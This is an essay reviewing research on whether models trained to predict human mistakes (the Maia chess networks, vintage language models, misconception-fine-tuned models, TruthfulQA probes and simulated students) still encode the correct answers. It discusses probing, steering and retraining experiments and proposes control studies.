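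The researchers compared Maia with two engines on about 500,000 positions from each band. They weakened Stockfish, a traditional engine, by limiting how deep it could search. For Leela, which learns by playing against itself, they used versions from different stages of training. The table shows how often some of these programs chose the move the person played, in the band where each did best.

| Program | Moves matched | Band where it did best |
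|---|---|---|
| Maia, trained on 1100–1199 | 50.8% | 1200–1299 |
| Maia, trained on 1500–1599 | 52.2% | 1700–1799 |
| Maia, trained on 1900–1999 | 52.9% | 1900–1999 |
| Leela, early in training | 26.3% | 1100–1199 |
| Leela, late in training | 46.0% | 1900–1999 |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900–1999 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900–1999 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900–1999 |

Across all bands, Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of moves, and no version of Leela did better than 46%. Maia reached 46% even in its worst case, when the network trained on the strongest band predicted the weakest players' moves. It also matched more moves than Leela at nearly every level of move quality, including blunders. An engine that always finds the best move can't match any blunders if its move is used as the prediction.

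Still, among versions of Stockfish, the strongest was the best at predicting 1100-rated players. If weak players were like engines that can't see far ahead, a shallow search should have predicted them better than a deep one. Accuracy didn't rise steadily with depth, since depth 1 beat depth 5, but depth 15 beat them both.

One explanation for the stronger program's better predictions is that weak players often play the best move, especially when it is obvious, such as recapturing a piece. A strong engine finds all of those moves. Limiting its search makes it miss some of them and make mistakes that people don't. So although the result looks like support for Yudkowsky's side, the correct move is a decent guess at what an amateur will do mainly because amateurs are often right.

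Adding search to Maia made its predictions worse by 5 to 10 percentage points. That fits Kulveit's view quite well, since a system that predicts a hurried amateur seems to do better without the calculation that the amateur skips. But search doesn't always hurt. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Allie, another predictor of human moves, matches 55.9% of moves with a form of search adapted for this task and 55.7% without it. The paper's own model, Maia-3, reaches 57.1% without search, and *Matilda* (2026), a paper on modelling strong and individual players, calls it the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. At most, search has added about 0.2 percentage points to the accuracy of a network that already predicts people well.

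A program without search may still look ahead inside its network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) confirms earlier evidence that Leela's network represents future moves while processing a position, before any search begins. Nobody seems to have looked for this in the original Maia, whose networks are much smaller.

Maia was trained to predict who would win the game as well as which moves people would play, with equal weight on each task. Good moves win more games than bad ones, so learning which positions are good would help Maia predict the winner, even in games between weak players. The child's homework in the subtraction example has no second task that would reward working out 57.

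### Predicting that a blunder is coming

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained separate networks to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder, using 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. Stockfish supplied the labels, so these networks learned from an outside source which moves were wrong.

On a test set in which half the moves were blunders, the best network predicted whether a player would blunder with 67.7% accuracy from the board alone, and 71.7% when also given the players' ratings, the time left on their clocks and Stockfish's score for the position. Predicting group behavior was easier. For positions that had come up more than ten times, a network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than a tenth of the players had blundered.

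McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tried using the move predictors for this task, but the specialised networks did far better. One would expect this if a network can predict mistakes without marking them as mistakes. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers give no figures and don't explain how they turned predicted moves into blunder warnings.

Anderson and colleagues show how far the truth alone can go on this task. In a position with n legal moves, of which b are blunders, they call b/n the *blunder potential*. It is the chance that someone choosing at random would blunder. Real players do much better than that, and their error rates roughly follow a simple formula, in which a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder:

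blunder rate = b / [c(n − b) + b]

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for amateurs playing three-minute games online and c ≈ 100 for top tournament players. If 6 of the 20 legal moves in a position are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of 2.8% for the amateurs and 0.4% for the top players. If 18 are blunders, the rates are 37.5% and 8.3%. The formula therefore predicts that a top player in a dangerous position will err more often than an amateur in a safe one. In the data, players rated 2700 did blunder more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

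Anderson and colleagues then trained a program on 600,000 amateur decisions, half of them blunders. It predicted blunders with 73% accuracy from the blunder potential alone, and 75% after they added the number of good and bad replies available to the opponent. Its accuracy was 55% from the players' ratings alone and 53% from the time remaining alone, and adding these to the other features did not raise it above 75%. They also showed 720 visitors to chess forums pairs of positions and asked in which one White had blundered. The visitors were right 69% of the time, and the program was right 79% of the time on this version of the task.

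The blunder potential uses no information about how people think, but calculating it requires knowing whether each legal move is sound. Knowing this is therefore a good way to predict whether a player will blunder, at least with few pieces on the board. It is much less useful for predicting which blunder the player will make, because the formula gives all the blunders in a position the same probability.

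In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In the examples that Anderson and colleagues give, the player already has a forced win, so the blunder isn't a deliberate gamble. They have no explanation for the pattern. Perhaps the stronger players have learned a rule that usually works but fails here, which would make these blunders the closest thing in chess to a misconception. A predictor that treated a weak player as a strong player who makes more random errors would wrongly expect weaker players to blunder more often in these positions.

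### One network for all ratings

The nine original Maia networks were separate. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network trained on 169 million games by players of all ratings. The network takes a position and both players' ratings as input, so a researcher can keep the position fixed and compare its predictions at different ratings. Giving a predictor information about a person's skill in this way is called *skill conditioning*.

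Maia-2 matched 53.3% of moves, averaged over three groups of players, compared with 51.4% for the best of the original networks. Its predictions also change more sensibly with skill. In about 27% of positions, the probability it gives to the correct move never falls as the player's rating rises, compared with about 1% for the original networks.

The first part of the network processes the board without using the players' ratings. The ratings enter only at the next stage, in layers that determine which features of the position to attend to. Tang and colleagues trained probes on the activations just before and after these layers. For two simple facts, whether the player has both bishops and whether the player can capture the opponent's queen, the rating made almost no difference to the probes' accuracy. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position, the probes did better before these layers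 than after them. After the layers, they also did better when the rating was higher.

Tang and colleagues suggest that the later layers may be adjusting for human imperfection. If so, Maia-2 first assesses the position fairly well and then loses some of that accuracy, more so when predicting weaker players. This is similar to Yudkowsky's actress, who performs a mistake while knowing the right answer.

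The first part of Maia-2's network doesn't receive the player's rating, so it has to provide what the later layers need whether the player is rated 1000 or 2000. The argument from a mixed population therefore applies to this part of the network because of how it is designed. Maia-2's training also rewarded it for predicting the result of the game and listing the legal moves, which gave it further incentive to learn about chess. A later layer may drop information simply because it isn't needed for choosing a move.

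### Recovering the best move at a low rating

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Playing Dumb*, the most direct test so far of whether a model that predicts mistakes has the correct answer. They tested whether Maia-2 has less chess knowledge available when it predicts a weak player's moves, or has the same knowledge and uses it differently.

Researchers collected 1,147,280 positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating but predicts the best move from some higher rating onward. For each position, the board and the network's weights stay the same, so only the rating can explain the switch.

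Next, they wrote definitions for 172 chess concepts that a computer can check on the current board. Most concern single squares, for instance whether the player attacks an opposing piece on e5 more times than the opponent defends it. Others cover forks (attacks on two pieces at once), pins, the safety of the king and queen, and features such as connected rooks. In 93.6% of the positions, at least one concept marked something that the prediction for a weak player failed to deal with and the prediction for a strong player handled correctly.

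Linear probes detected the concepts with about 96% accuracy, which hardly changed across the eleven rating levels (the standard deviation for a typical concept was 0.57 percentage points). The network also encodes the concepts in much the same way at each level. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate on activations from the lowest.

To test whether the network could use this information, Jiao and colleagues retrained only Maia-2's output layer, the last step of the calculation, which turns the final activations into a score for each move. They trained a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts, rewarding it for choosing the best move at every rating, and tested it on new positions involving the same concept.

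In another experiment, they left the output layer alone and *steered* the network, which means changing its activations while it runs. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features, to find the features most closely associated with each concept, then amplified those features. As a control, they amplified randomly chosen features. The table shows how often Maia-2 chose the best move.

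| Rating given to Maia-2 | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Retraining the output layer nearly removed the difference between weak and strong ratings. At ratings where Maia-2 had previously got a position wrong, its blunder rate fell from 52.5% to 8.0%. Amplifying the concept features reduced the rate to 32.1%. Steering changed the probes' accuracy in detecting the concepts by an average of only 0.86 percentage points.

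Jiao and colleagues ran two further tests of whether the new output layers had learned to play chess during the retraining. First, they tried each new layer on positions chosen for other concepts. It mostly did worse than the original output layer, so it hadn't become a better player in general. Second, they retrained the output layers using only activations from the highest rating, then tested them at low ratings. Accuracy below 1200 was still 80.0%. The activations behind a weak player's predicted blunder therefore resemble those behind a strong player's good move closely enough for the same output layer to work on both.

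### How much the recovered moves prove

The output layer takes weighted sums of the activations, so retraining it on best moves amounts to training a linear probe for the best move. In these positions, then, the best move is *encoded* while Maia-2 predicts a blunder, and a small change to the model makes it output the best move instead. Encoding the correct answer and producing it after a small change are two of the stronger senses of "knowing" it, and the evidence for each is better here than for subtraction.

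It is unclear how far this result generalises, because Jiao and colleagues kept only positions that Maia-2 solves at a high rating. Tang and colleagues found that only about 22% of positions follow the pattern of a wrong move at low ratings and the best move from some rating upwards. If Maia-2 gets a position wrong at every rating, it may have no better answer to recover.

The selection also affects the 14.4% figure. By definition, Maia-2 gets all of these positions wrong at its lowest setting, for players rated below 1100, so the 14.4% comes entirely from the next setting, 1100 to 1199.

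A second filter seems more serious to me as an objection to the figure of 82.8%.

A position counted towards a concept only if the best move acted on that concept. If the concept is a poorly defended enemy piece on e5, acting on it means capturing the piece, and often only a few legal moves do that. An output layer trained on such positions can do well by learning to prefer captures on e5, which would also explain why it did badly on positions chosen for other concepts. The filter effectively gives each layer information about which feature of the position matters, and the weak player may fail to notice exactly that feature.

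The probes' 96% accuracy also does not show that Maia-2 knows the best move. Recognising that a piece is under attack is not enough to find it, since a position can contain many attacked pieces and most of them may be irrelevant to the best move. The 172 concepts include the two simple facts that Tang and colleagues found to be unaffected by rating, the pair of bishops and the possible capture of the queen, but not Stockfish's evaluation, which did vary with rating. Jiao and colleagues deliberately left out anything that depends on looking several moves ahead, and they propose testing planning and long-term judgement next. Their results are therefore compatible with Maia-2 losing some of its deeper understanding of a position at low ratings.

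Even if Maia-2 encodes the best move at low ratings, it may not use that move to predict the blunder. Some players below 1100 presumably find the best move even in these positions, so predicting a mixed population is enough to explain why Maia-2 encodes both moves. Jiao and colleagues didn't overwrite the encoded best move to see whether the predicted blunder changed.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) suggests that the rating given to Maia-3 affects more than the final choice among moves the network has already evaluated. Litman switched off each of the network's 128 attention heads, which pass information between squares, one at a time and measured how much the score of a particular move changed. He then calculated the average depth, across the network's eight layers, at which the heads mattered. As the rating rose from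 700 to 2500, this depth increased by 0.5 to 0.9 of a layer for moves that attack the king and queen at once, and by 0.2 to 0.3 of a layer even for blunders, although these became less probable.

So at low ratings, the prediction relies relatively more on early layers. This slightly favors Kulveit's picture, in which a system predicts a weaker player by running a simpler process, over one in which the network completes a strong player's analysis and then degrades it. But the shift is small, and Litman's method doesn't test whether the network encodes the best move along the way.

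A network that has no human mistakes to predict can also contain the right answer but give a wrong one. Sandmann and colleagues applied Leela's output stage to the activations after each layer to find the move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle layer but not at the last. The final choice was usually a quiet move, while the solution was often a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network away from its tendency toward safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Leela learned from games against itself, so imitation of weak players can't be the cause. Finding a hidden right answer in Maia-2 therefore doesn't establish that predicting mistakes put it there.

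### The missing control

Maia-2 is trained to predict the moves of strong players as well as weak ones, and that alone could explain the knowledge it has at low ratings. Running the same tests on a network trained only on weak players' games would help check this, but no published study appears to have done so. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the source of the probing method that Jiao and colleagues use, examined a network that learned from games against itself. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) probed a network that plays at grandmaster level.

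The original Maia network for players rated 1100 to 1199 would be a good place to start because its training data included no games between strong players and its weights are public. Researchers could probe it for the 172 concepts, then train a new output layer to pick the best move in the positions that Jiao and colleagues used. If the new layer did much worse than it did with Maia-2, the moves recovered from Maia-2 would probably depend heavily on the strong players in its training data. If it did equally well, learning to predict weak players would be enough to produce that knowledge. Researchers should also test an untrained network of the same design to measure how much the probes and new output layers can recover from the arrangement of the pieces.

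The closest existing experiment suggests that a network trained to predict amateur moves could contain more knowledge of chess than the players' ratings would suggest. *Transcendence* describes two networks trained on written game moves, one from players rated up to 1000 and the other from players rated up to 1300. Both played at about a 1500 level when they almost always chose the move they rated most probable. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

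The proposed explanation is that choosing the most common move works like a majority vote. Different players make different blunders, so the most common move in a position is often better than the move a typical player would make. This might also be why most of the Maia networks in the table were best at predicting players rated slightly above those they had learned from, although stronger players are easier to predict anyway. A vote removes only the errors that players don't share, so if most players in a rating band make the same mistake, that mistake is still the most probable move.

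Mistakes that nearly all weak players make would therefore be the best test. Some of the positions that Anderson and colleagues studied occur thousands of times in amateur games, and a tablebase gives the correct moves with certainty. Researchers could pick out the positions in which nearly every player in a low rating band blunders, and train a network only on that band's games, without including the results. In those positions, giving the correct move a substantial probability would increase the network's loss. If the network still encoded the correct move, and changing that encoding altered the predicted blunder, this would be evidence for Yudkowsky's side, and the presence of strong players in the training data couldn't explain it.

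## Language models trained on mistaken answers

Language models allow a rough equivalent of the control that is missing for chess. On some questions, everyone who wrote before a certain year was mistaken, so a model trained only on older text is exposed to the misconception many times but never to the correction. In other experiments, the training data included the correct answers, but under a different name, at an earlier stage, or mixed in with the misconceptions on the web. Comparing these cases helps separate what a model learns by predicting mistakes from what it learns elsewhere.

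### Models that never saw the correction

Several groups have recently trained *vintage* language models, which learn only from text published before a cut-off year. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and case law. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on text written between 1700 and 1913. Smaller models cover London texts from 1800 to 1875 (TimeCapsuleLLM), Victorian writing (Mr. Chatterbox) and English up to 1900 (GPT-1900). Others include a Polish family, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), and a classical Chinese model, *Lüshi-1840* (2026). *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that training limits what these models know, whereas a modern chatbot asked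 to speak as a Victorian is playing a role.

Some of these models' answers are what one would expect from their training text. According to Hackaday's *Living In The (LLM) Past* (2026), TimeCapsuleLLM answers that travel to the moon is impossible. The training text of *GPT-1905* stops just before Einstein's 1905 papers, and its maker reports that the model has learned Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity or the photon.

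The moon is a slightly awkward example, because in 1865 Jules Verne published a novel about a flight there. TimeCapsuleLLM's training text may well mention such journeys, but nobody writing before 1876 could have confirmed that they were possible.

These answers are evidence about misconceptions only if the models' training data contained nothing from after their cut-offs. Luo and colleagues tested this with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. They first measured how poorly each model predicted a description of each event, using the loss in bits per byte of text. The vintage models' loss began to rise for events around the cut-off and was higher for later ones, while the loss for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, stayed roughly flat.

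They then asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events and give the year. The table shows the share of events each model recalled, using that model's best-scoring version. The strict score requires the correct year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. The lenient score doesn't require the year.

| Model | Cut-off | Before cut-off: strict | Before cut-off: lenient | After cut-off: strict | After cut-off: lenient |
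|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM's scores of zero are almost no evidence about its cut-off, because it couldn't explain events from before 1875 either. Only talkie can explain enough events from before its cut-off for its failures on later events to be good evidence of that cut-off.

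Levine and colleagues report that even talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, all of which came after its intended cutoff date. Luo and colleagues traced two similar leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals. The library catalogue dated each periodical by the year the series began, so the filter missed later volumes.

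Modern knowledge can also leak in through the training that turns a vintage model into a chatbot. Levine and colleagues used Claude, a modern model, to judge talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, and they accept that this influenced its behaviour. Luo and colleagues instead restricted TypewriterLM's example answers to words found in the old documents, plus a short list of common function words. Tests for period misconceptions should probably start with the models as they were before this training.

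### Old beliefs and outdated ones

A vintage model can also give an old answer even when its training text contains a newer one. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* describes asking 100 copies of talkie what year it was. The median answer was around 1860. When asked about the current US president, talkie named James Buchanan in one reply and gave Abraham Lincoln as his expected successor.

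Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* quotes talkie's prediction that films with sound "will never replace silent films". By the end of 1930, sound films had largely replaced silent ones in Hollywood, and the newspapers in talkie's training text must have covered the change. The model was probably trained on both the sceptics' opinion and the news that refuted it. If so, its answer belongs with the mixed populations discussed earlier, and a different prompt might have produced the correct one.

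Other answers don't seem to reflect a common belief of any period. Futurism also reports a prediction that the sun will have stopped shining by 1999, which may just be the invention of a fairly weak model.

The clearest cases are therefore questions that nobody had answered correctly by the cut-off. A vintage model can have a misconception about such a question without knowing the correct answer in any of the five senses, unless it can work out the answer for itself. No prompt could get GPT-1905 to use the word "photon" as a name for a particle of light, and a small change to the model that made it do so would teach it the word rather than reveal something it already knew. Like the child's rule, this is evidence against the claim that predicting people's mistakes *always* requires knowing the correct answer.

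But these are also the easiest cases for Kulveit's side. A model can store "travel to the moon is impossible" in the same way as "the capital of Australia is Sydney", and repeating a memorized error is unlikely to require knowing the correct answer. Rules that produce errors would be a harder test. Vintage models can't provide that test for school subtraction, because old textbooks teach the correct method, borrowing.

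Before 1905, physicists added speeds. If a spaceship moving at half the speed of light fires a projectile forwards at half the speed of light relative to itself, the old rule gives the projectile the full speed of light. Einstein's rule divides that sum by 1 + (0.5 × 0.5), which gives 0.8 of the speed of light. Everyone in GPT-1905's training text would have used the old rule, which gives an answer to any new problem. If the model also used it on problems it had never seen, it would be applying an error rule without having been trained on the correct one.

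A more capable model might derive Einstein's rule from the experiments of the time. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Talkie is far from that, but it can occasionally go beyond its sources. Levine and colleagues showed it some short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked it to write new ones. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus to a minus. All its correct programs were either a single simple line or an example with small changes.

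A model could work out a correct answer that is absent from its training text, and this should happen more often as vintage models improve. Even then, training wouldn't reward a model for using Einstein's rule to predict what a physicist in 1900 would write.

### The correct answer under another name

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to follow a rule that introduces errors when it contains "Bob". They fine-tuned eight base models on each of twelve sets of questions, for a total of 96 models.

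Two of Bob's rules make a useful comparison:

- *Raising the first digit.* The prompt gives an equation, and the model has to answer true or false. Bob accepts an answer only if it is the correct sum with its first digit raised by one. He rejects 47 + 25 = 72 and accepts 47 + 25 = 82.
- *Looking for negation.* The prompt gives two sentences and asks whether one implies or contradicts the other. Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". He can get it right or wrong without considering what either sentence means.

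Bob's addition rule changes the correct sum, while his negation rule does not use the correct answer. If models encode the correct answer because they need it to predict mistakes, a probe should find it more easily in the addition models than in the negation models.

Mallen and colleagues trained probes to predict Alice's answers from the activations on Alice's prompts, then tested them on Bob's. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random false one, a measure known as AUROC, on which 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. They then expressed the result as a share of a gap:

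share recovered = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe that has learned to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the probes learned only from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and then judged the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor averaged 0.53 in this test and the ceiling 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of the gap, for a score of just under 0.8.

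On this harder test, the best method recovered 81% of the gap for addition and 86% for the negation rule, so the correct answer was at least as easy to read from the model when Bob's rule didn't use it. The small difference means little, because the figures vary a lot between sets of questions (the method recovered only 49% for subtraction). But there is no sign that models encode the correct answer because they have to predict a distorted one.

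The more obvious reason is that the same network has to answer correctly for Alice. The layout of the addition prompt makes this especially hard to avoid, because the name comes after the equation. These models read from left to right, so the network processes the equation before it reaches the name and has to prepare for both answers. Maia-2's design has a similar effect, since the first part of that network doesn't receive the player's rating.

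In the negation task the name comes first, so a network that has read "Bob" could ignore the meaning of both sentences and look for "not". The probes suggest that it still compares the meanings. Perhaps the comparison is left over from earlier training. The models already had some ability to compare sentences before the experiment, and Mallen and colleagues usually changed them only slightly, with a method that adjusts a small number of added parameters. The loss penalises wrong predictions of Bob's answers but not unnecessary calculations.

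Mallen and colleagues trained a detector on the network's normal activations for Alice's easy questions, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with a score of 0.95. Such a detector is useful for warning that a model has stopped tracking the truth, but this result isn't good evidence that the model also represents Bob's answers as mistakes. The activations could differ simply because the name or the rule is different.

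These models know the correct answers in the sense that they give them under another prompt, and they also encode those answers while predicting Bob's. Neither fact shows that a model uses the correct answers to predict Bob's, and it does not need them to apply the negation rule.

### Teaching a capable model a misconception

Liu and colleagues came close to testing what happens without Alice, using school algebra. They fine-tuned three chat models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters on worked solutions that contain a misconception. All three were general-purpose assistants that could already solve equations, so the question is how the fine-tuning affected that ability.

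Two pupils solve the equation 5x = 2(x + 6) incorrectly. One multiplies only the first term in the bracket by 2. The other expands the bracket correctly but divides the wrong way round at the end.

| Step | Correct solution | Multiplies only the first term | Divides the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the bracket | 5x = 2x + 12 | 5x = 2x + 6 | 5x = 2x + 12 |
| Collect the terms in x | 3x = 12 | 3x = 6 | 3x = 12 |
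| Divide | x = 4 | x = 2 | x = 3/12 |

Liu and colleagues' program produces solutions like these for 16 types of equation. They trained some models on a single misconception, to simulate one pupil, and others on ten misconceptions together, to simulate an experienced tutor who has seen many. To succeed, a model had to reproduce its misconceptions at least 90% of the time where they apply. A simulated pupil also had to solve 90% of equations of the other types correctly, and a simulated tutor had to solve 90% of equations of all types correctly when asked to.

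The models trained on a single misconception applied it too widely and became worse at solving equations correctly. Mixing correct solutions into the training data prevented this, even when they made up only 25% of it. The models trained on ten misconceptions did not need correct solutions in their training data, and they became better overall at solving equations correctly.

The table suggests a possible reason why ten misconceptions do less damage than one, though Liu and colleagues' experiments don't test it directly. Each faulty solution has only one wrong step, so a pupil who divides the wrong way round still expands the bracket correctly. A training set that also includes a pupil who expands the bracket incorrectly but divides correctly therefore contains correct examples of both steps. Because the data mixes correct and incorrect versions of each step, training penalises a model that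 neglects the correct version. With one misconception, the training data never shows the affected step done correctly.

A different explanation is that a model trained on several misconceptions has to use the prompt to select which one to apply. Solving the equation correctly can then be one more option. A model with only one misconception to learn can reduce its loss without using the prompt.

The models also failed to learn from wrong final answers without worked steps, however many examples they saw. Liu and colleagues conclude that a final answer doesn't show where the error enters the solution. This is a problem for the second premise of Kulveit's argument, that a learning system can acquire people's shortcuts, since much of what people publish is answers without working. But the models might have failed because writing "x = 2" straight after the equation requires doing the whole calculation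 at once, which could be difficult for small models even with the correct rule.

The damage from training on a single misconception is expected given the training loss, because the correct answer never follows the question in the training data. The damage alone doesn't show whether the model lost its ability to do algebra or only stopped showing it. One could test this by fine-tuning the damaged model on correct solutions to a few types of equation and checking whether its accuracy on the other types also recovers. A quick recovery would suggest that the knowledge had survived. The 25% result can't distinguish between the two possibilities, because that experiment included correct examples throughout training, which may have kept the model from losing the ability at all.

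### Fine-tuning a model to speak for the past

There is some evidence that language models still know the correct answers after being trained on mistaken factual beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B separately for each of 15 historical figures, such as Darwin, using 300 questions and answers in the figure's voice. The figures' beliefs included claims now known to be false, for example that light waves travel through a substance called the aether.

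The model stayed in character 98% of the time when asked about its name, birthplace and similar details. To test whether it had also changed internally, Sturgeon and colleagues scored the period's false beliefs with a truth probe, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Fine-tuning raised the score by only 0.05. When a user challenged one of these beliefs by asking "Are you sure?" and saying that many experts disagreed, the model defended it 14% of the time.

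However, the probe didn't clearly mark the falsehoods as false. They scored 0.43 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.86 for true statements that people of the period also accepted. A score near the middle could mean that the model is uncertain about some of these claims, or that the probe partly responds to how familiar or plausible a claim sounds.

More intensive training had a larger effect. Open Character Training, which also trains the model on the character's reflections about itself, raised the probe's score by 0.12, and by 0.09 on a smaller model. After this training, the larger model defended the false beliefs 62% of the time and reasoned from them in 70% of follow-up questions. Its behaviour changed much more than the probe's score did.

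A model fine-tuned to talk like Darwin and a model trained only on text from Darwin's lifetime might both write that light travels through the aether. Only the fine-tuned model ever learned the correction, and its network still contains it, at least to the extent that the probe can be trusted.

Researchers could also use the same probing method on vintage models. They could train a truth probe on statements that were as true in 1900 as they are now, then test it on the claim that the aether exists. If the probe classified that claim as true in GPT-1900, it would be tracking what the writers of the training text believed. This test would help separate truth from expert opinion, because the experts of 1900 were confidently wrong about several things that can now be checked.

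### Popular misconceptions on the open web

Ordinary training data is messier than the data in any of these experiments. It mixes misconceptions with corrections, often on the same page, in proportions that nobody controls.

The best-known test for this situation is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021. The best model of the time gave truthful answers to 58% of its 817 questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models tended to do worse, which is easy to explain if better predictors of text are also better at predicting common falsehoods. Those models are now long out of date, but the question remains whether they internally represented the correct answers when they gave false ones.

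In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied eleven models, from the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5-14B. They gave each model TruthfulQA questions, each with either a correct answer or a popular wrong one, and trained a linear probe on the model's internal activations to distinguish the correct answers from the wrong ones. No question appeared in both the training and the test set. On the same scale as before, where 0.5 is chance, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.97.

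The signal is simple enough to detect by averaging the activations for correct and incorrect answers separately, then classifying a new answer by which average it is closer to. In a space of two to eight dimensions, this works about as well as a trained probe. On GPT-2, 25 labelled examples were enough to reach 90% of the score obtained with the full data.

Pushing the activations along the probe's direction also changed Qwen2-7B's rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points. This is some evidence that the model knows the correct answer in the stronger sense, where a small change to the model brings that answer out, but the effect is modest.

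Cho and colleagues compared their probes with two methods that rely on a model's output. One prompts the model to estimate how likely the answer is to be true, and the other measures how much the meaning of its answers varies when it is given the same question repeatedly. The probes did far better on TruthfulQA, but about as well on ordinary factual questions.

One reading of this is that the output reflects what people tend to write, even where popular opinion is wrong, while the network's activations contain better information. Yudkowsky's side would expect this. But the probe has also learned from hundreds of labelled examples what correct answers *in TruthfulQA* look like, and the output has not. Because the questions were chosen for having a common wrong answer, the model's own confidence starts at a disadvantage, and a probe could outperform it by learning something about how the questions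 were written.

The transfer results make this second reading hard to dismiss. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe on one set of questions and tested it on another, its score fell to between 0.39 and 0.66. A probe that scores 0.39 ranks wrong answers above right ones more often than not, which shouldn't happen if it had found a general mark of truth.

The score for the smallest GPT-2 supports the same conclusion. That model dates from 2019, two years before TruthfulQA, so it can't have memorised the test, and it had learned very few facts by today's standards. The probe still reached 0.80. It may have detected a difference in tone, as popular misconceptions often make a dramatic claim ("you will go blind") and the correct answers often deny one ("nothing happens"). Cho and colleagues checked that answer length and other surface features didn't explain their results, but it is harder to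 rule out that the probe was detecting denials.

Training one probe on several sets of questions together raised its score to between 0.73 and 0.91 for chat models with at least a billion parameters. The models may have a common representation of correctness, which a probe can find only if its training examples are varied enough to keep it from learning something else. The probe may also have learned a separate cue for each set of questions. Testing it on a kind of question that was missing from its training would show which explanation is right.

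These results also don't establish that a model knows better than it writes. Cho and colleagues supplied the answers themselves and read the model's activations at the end of each one. Suppose a model has just read that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the probe classifies this as wrong. The model may have detected the error only after reading it, so it might not have detected the error before writing the same answer itself. It could also detect that Sydney is wrong without knowing that the capital is Canberra.

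To show that a model has the correct answer while it predicts the mistaken one, researchers would have to decode "Canberra" from its activations before it writes "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. Joshi and colleagues probed Alpaca's activations just before the answer began, but only to predict whether the answer would be true.

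## Language models asked to play a mistaken person

Current chatbots can easily work out that 182 − 125 is 57. Education researchers have begun to study whether this ability helps or hinders a chatbot asked to answer as a child who would write 63, because they use language models as *simulated students*. Trainee teachers practise on these simulated students, and developers use them to test AI tutors. A simulated student that makes a child's mistake but drops it at the first hint is of little use for either purpose.

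The Maia chess networks and the fine-tuned algebra models learned from examples of the mistakes they reproduce. Most simulated students are instead chatbots that developers trained to give correct answers and that researchers then ask to play someone who is wrong. They are therefore weak evidence about what a model learns from predicting mistakes, but good evidence about how a model that has the correct answer responds when its role calls for a different one.

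### Working out a wrong answer from the right one

People who write multiple-choice tests need *distractors*, wrong options that tempt pupils who have a misconception. Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?*, asked two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, to write three distractors for each of 429 school mathematics questions, and analysed a sample of the models' written reasoning. In 92.5% of DeepSeek's samples and 97.8% of GLM's, the model solved the whole problem correctly before it proposed any wrong answer. In about three-quarters of those cases, it then returned to one step of the solution and put an error there. For example, (6 + 9m)/3 equals 2 + 3m, but dividing only the 6 by 3 gives the distractor 2 + 9m.

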